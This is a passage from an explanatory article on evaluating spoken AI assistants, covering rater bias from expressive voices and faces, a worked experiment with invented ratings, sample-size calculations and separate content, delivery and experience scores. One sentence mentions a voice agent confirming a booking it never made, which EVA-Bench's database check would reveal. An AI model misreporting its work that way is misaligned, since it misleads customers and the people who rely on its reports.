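An evaluation also needs reliable measurements of delivery. Software can easily measure loudness or pitch, but judging whether the delivery suits the words is harder. *Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested eight automated judges on recordings with deliberate faults, such as a mismatched emotion or stress on the wrong syllable, and found that none reliably detected the full range of faults.

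### Checking raters against known answers

To measure how well raters tell correct answers from incorrect ones, evaluators need answers whose correctness they already know. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave judges written answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

In a spoken test, evaluators can mix answers already checked for errors with ordinary ones, without telling raters which are which, and count how many known errors raters miss in each voice. When the agent has to complete a task rather than answer a question, software can check the result. EVA-Bench compares the customer database at the end of a call with what it should contain, which would reveal a booking the agent confirmed but never made.

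Including questions with known correct answers doesn't remove the bias from the other ratings, but it shows how large the bias is on similar material. This method won't work for questions without a correct answer, such as how to comfort a friend. Experts also have to write and check the answers, and evaluators have to keep adding new ones because raters may remember or look up the old ones.

### A worked experiment

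Suppose a developer wants to know whether an expressive voice makes raters misjudge accuracy. The experiment could use 100 factual questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer that differ in one detail, such as whether ethanol boils at 78 or 87 degrees Celsius. The errors should be ones that some raters will notice and others won't, since the voice can't cause raters to miss an error that everyone or nobody would notice.

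The developer records both answers to each question in a flat voice and again in an expressive one, which makes four recordings per question. Bamgbose and colleagues, for example, used software to change the pitch, loudness and vowel length of a clean synthetic recording, so the speaker and the words stayed the same.

A separate group of listeners, not just the developer, should first confirm that the expressive version sounds more expressive and that both versions are equally easy to transcribe. When three trained linguists judged expressiveness for Bamgbose and colleagues, their agreement was only 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement was 0.82 on whether the stress fell on the right syllable of a word.

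Each rater hears 20 of the questions, five in each of the four versions, and never hears the same question twice. The developer rotates the versions between raters so that every recording gets about the same number of ratings. After each answer, the rater uses a 0-to-100 slider to rate how likely the answer is to be correct. Questions about the voice come only at the end.

The table shows invented average ratings.

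| | Flat voice | Expressive voice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70 | 76 | +6 |
| Incorrect answers | 50 | 61 | +11 |
| Gap between them | 20 | 15 | −5 |

The expressive voice raised ratings by 6 points for correct answers and 11 for incorrect ones, so the average effect of delivery is 8.5 points. Correct answers scored 20 points higher than incorrect ones in the flat voice and 15 points higher in the expressive voice, so the average effect of accuracy is 17.5 points. Accuracy affected ratings more than delivery did, but the expressive voice reduced the rating gap between correct and incorrect answers by a quarter.

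An experiment with only correct answers would have found a rise of 6 points, which would have looked harmless. Subtracting 8.5 points from every expressive answer would not restore the 20-point gap.

As in the smart-speaker experiments, the smaller gap might partly reflect the limits of the rating scale. To check, the developer can count how often a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. This rate depends only on the order of the scores, so compressing them doesn't change it unless that creates ties. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, the correct answer would score higher 71% of the time with the flat voice and 66% with the expressive one.

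These four averages don't show which voice is distorting the ratings. The expressive voice may make errors sound plausible, or the flat one may make people unusually suspicious. Adding a group that reads the transcripts would help. If readers also rated correct answers about 20 points higher than incorrect ones, the problem would more likely be the expressive voice.

### How many raters the experiment needs

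For a simple comparison of two groups in which each person gives one rating, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here *d* is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.2 is 5 points, and detecting it takes about 390 people per group, or 780 in total.

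Lost discrimination is harder to detect. The 5-point loss in the example is a difference between two gaps, each of which is a difference between two averages, so four averages contribute noise instead of two. Detecting it takes about 785 ratings for each of the four versions, or 3,140 in total, which is four times as many as the simple comparison needs for an effect of the same size.

About 160 raters giving 20 ratings each would be enough to supply the 3,140 ratings, provided they don't differ too much in how they respond to the voices. Each of the 400 recordings would get eight ratings. Broukhim and colleagues paid raters $12 an hour. At that rate and their listeners' pace, the raters' pay would total roughly $700.

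The number of speakers also limits how precisely an evaluation can estimate the average effect of expressiveness. If the effect varies between speakers with a standard deviation of 6 points, an estimate from four speakers will have a standard error of at least 3 points, however many people rate the recordings. With 16 speakers, this minimum falls to 1.5 points. The developer should therefore divide the questions among many speakers and record each speaker in both a flat and an expressive manner.

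Published advice on how many raters to use addresses different goals. Broukhim and colleagues recommend three or four raters for moderate reliability and about nine for good reliability in the average score of a single answer. Anand and colleagues found that a ranking of five to seven synthetic voices stabilised with 100 to 200 raters, although small gaps between adjacent voices remained uncertain. Neither recommendation establishes how many ratings are needed to detect a decline in raters' ability to tell better answers from worse ones.

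A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the voice had no effect, and Cooper and colleagues urge caution about such claims. With 390 people per group and the same spread of ratings, the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way. If the estimate were zero, an 8-point effect would be very unlikely, but a 3-point effect would still be quite possible. The developer should decide in advance how large an effect must be to matter, and check that the whole range around the estimate falls below that size.

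Cooper and colleagues also say that a report on a listening test should include the number of listeners, the number of recordings per system, the number of ratings per recording, the exact question, the scale and the statistical test. They warn against comparing average ratings from separate tests, because people judge a recording partly by what else they hear. If a new voice scores 76 this month and the old one scored 70 last month, the developer still has to test both together to find out whether listeners prefer the new one.

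### Adding a face

The same design works for an avatar if every group hears identical audio. One group hears it with no face, another sees a neutral face, and a third sees an expressive face. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of adding a face, and comparing the last two shows the effect of its expressions. Each group should rate both correct and incorrect answers, to show whether the face affects how well raters tell them apart.

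The neutral face still has to move its lips in time with the words, or raters may react to the poor lip sync instead of the lack of expression. Raters who aren't shown a face could see a simple moving sound wave, so that everyone has something to look at. The developer also has to record the answers beforehand, because the words could vary between groups in live conversations.

An expressive face may look odd with a flat voice, as may a neutral face with a lively one. If a study uses only one voice, researchers could mistake the effect of a poor match for an effect of the face. Crossing the three face conditions with two voices and two levels of accuracy gives 12 versions of each question. Starting with one moderately expressive voice would reduce this to six, and researchers could add the second voice only if the face makes a difference. The study also needs several faces, for the same reason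 it needs several speakers.

Testing two differences instead of one gives two chances for a false alarm. If the developer allows a 2.5% risk of a false alarm on each test, detecting an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 475 people per group, or about 1,425 across three groups, when each person gives one rating. Far fewer people would be enough if each rated many answers.

### Whether controlled tests are realistic enough

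A test without the real delivery arguably measures something nobody will experience, because users don't hear every assistant in the same voice or read a transcript before they listen. Warmth, timing and clarity also help make an assistant good. A developer who relied only on transcripts might release an accurate assistant that people found unbearable to listen to.

But realistic tests can miss errors. Gan and colleagues analysed feedback from 621 people who found some fault with a voice assistant. About 43% complained of robotic or unnatural speech, while fewer than 5% mentioned incorrect or unreliable information. The complaints can't show whether the assistants made few mistakes or people didn't notice them. A developer who relied on this feedback would work mainly on the voice.

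It is better to run both kinds of test and keep the scores separate.

| Score | How to obtain it | Decisions it should inform |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Ratings of transcripts, known answers, and a check that the audio matches the text | Whether the model is accurate enough for a task, and how to train its wording |
| Delivery | Ratings of the same words in different voices or with different faces | Which voices and faces to offer, and how to train the speech or animation |
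| Whole experience | Live conversations with the real voice, speed and wording | Which assistant people would rather use, and whether a new version is pleasant enough to release |

EVA-Bench similarly scores accuracy and experience separately. A call passes on accuracy only if the agent completes the task, keeps to the facts and the company's policy, and says important details correctly. It passes on experience if the agent speaks at the right time, keeps its replies short and moves the conversation forward. None of the 12 systems tested passed more than half of its calls on both measures. A single average could have hidden a serious weakness on one measure. However, the callers were simulated and software did the scoring, so the experience score doesn't show whether people would like the voice.

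For some decisions, a test has to be realistic and include known errors. A hospital might want to know whether nurses will notice when a spoken assistant gives the wrong dose. A transcript test can show how often the assistant is wrong, and a satisfaction survey can show whether nurses like it, but neither shows how many wrong doses they would accept. The hospital would have to play them correct and incorrect doses in the assistant's real voice during a simulation. If nurses missed too many errors, the hospital could require them to check the dose on a screen, however well the assistant scored on the other tests.
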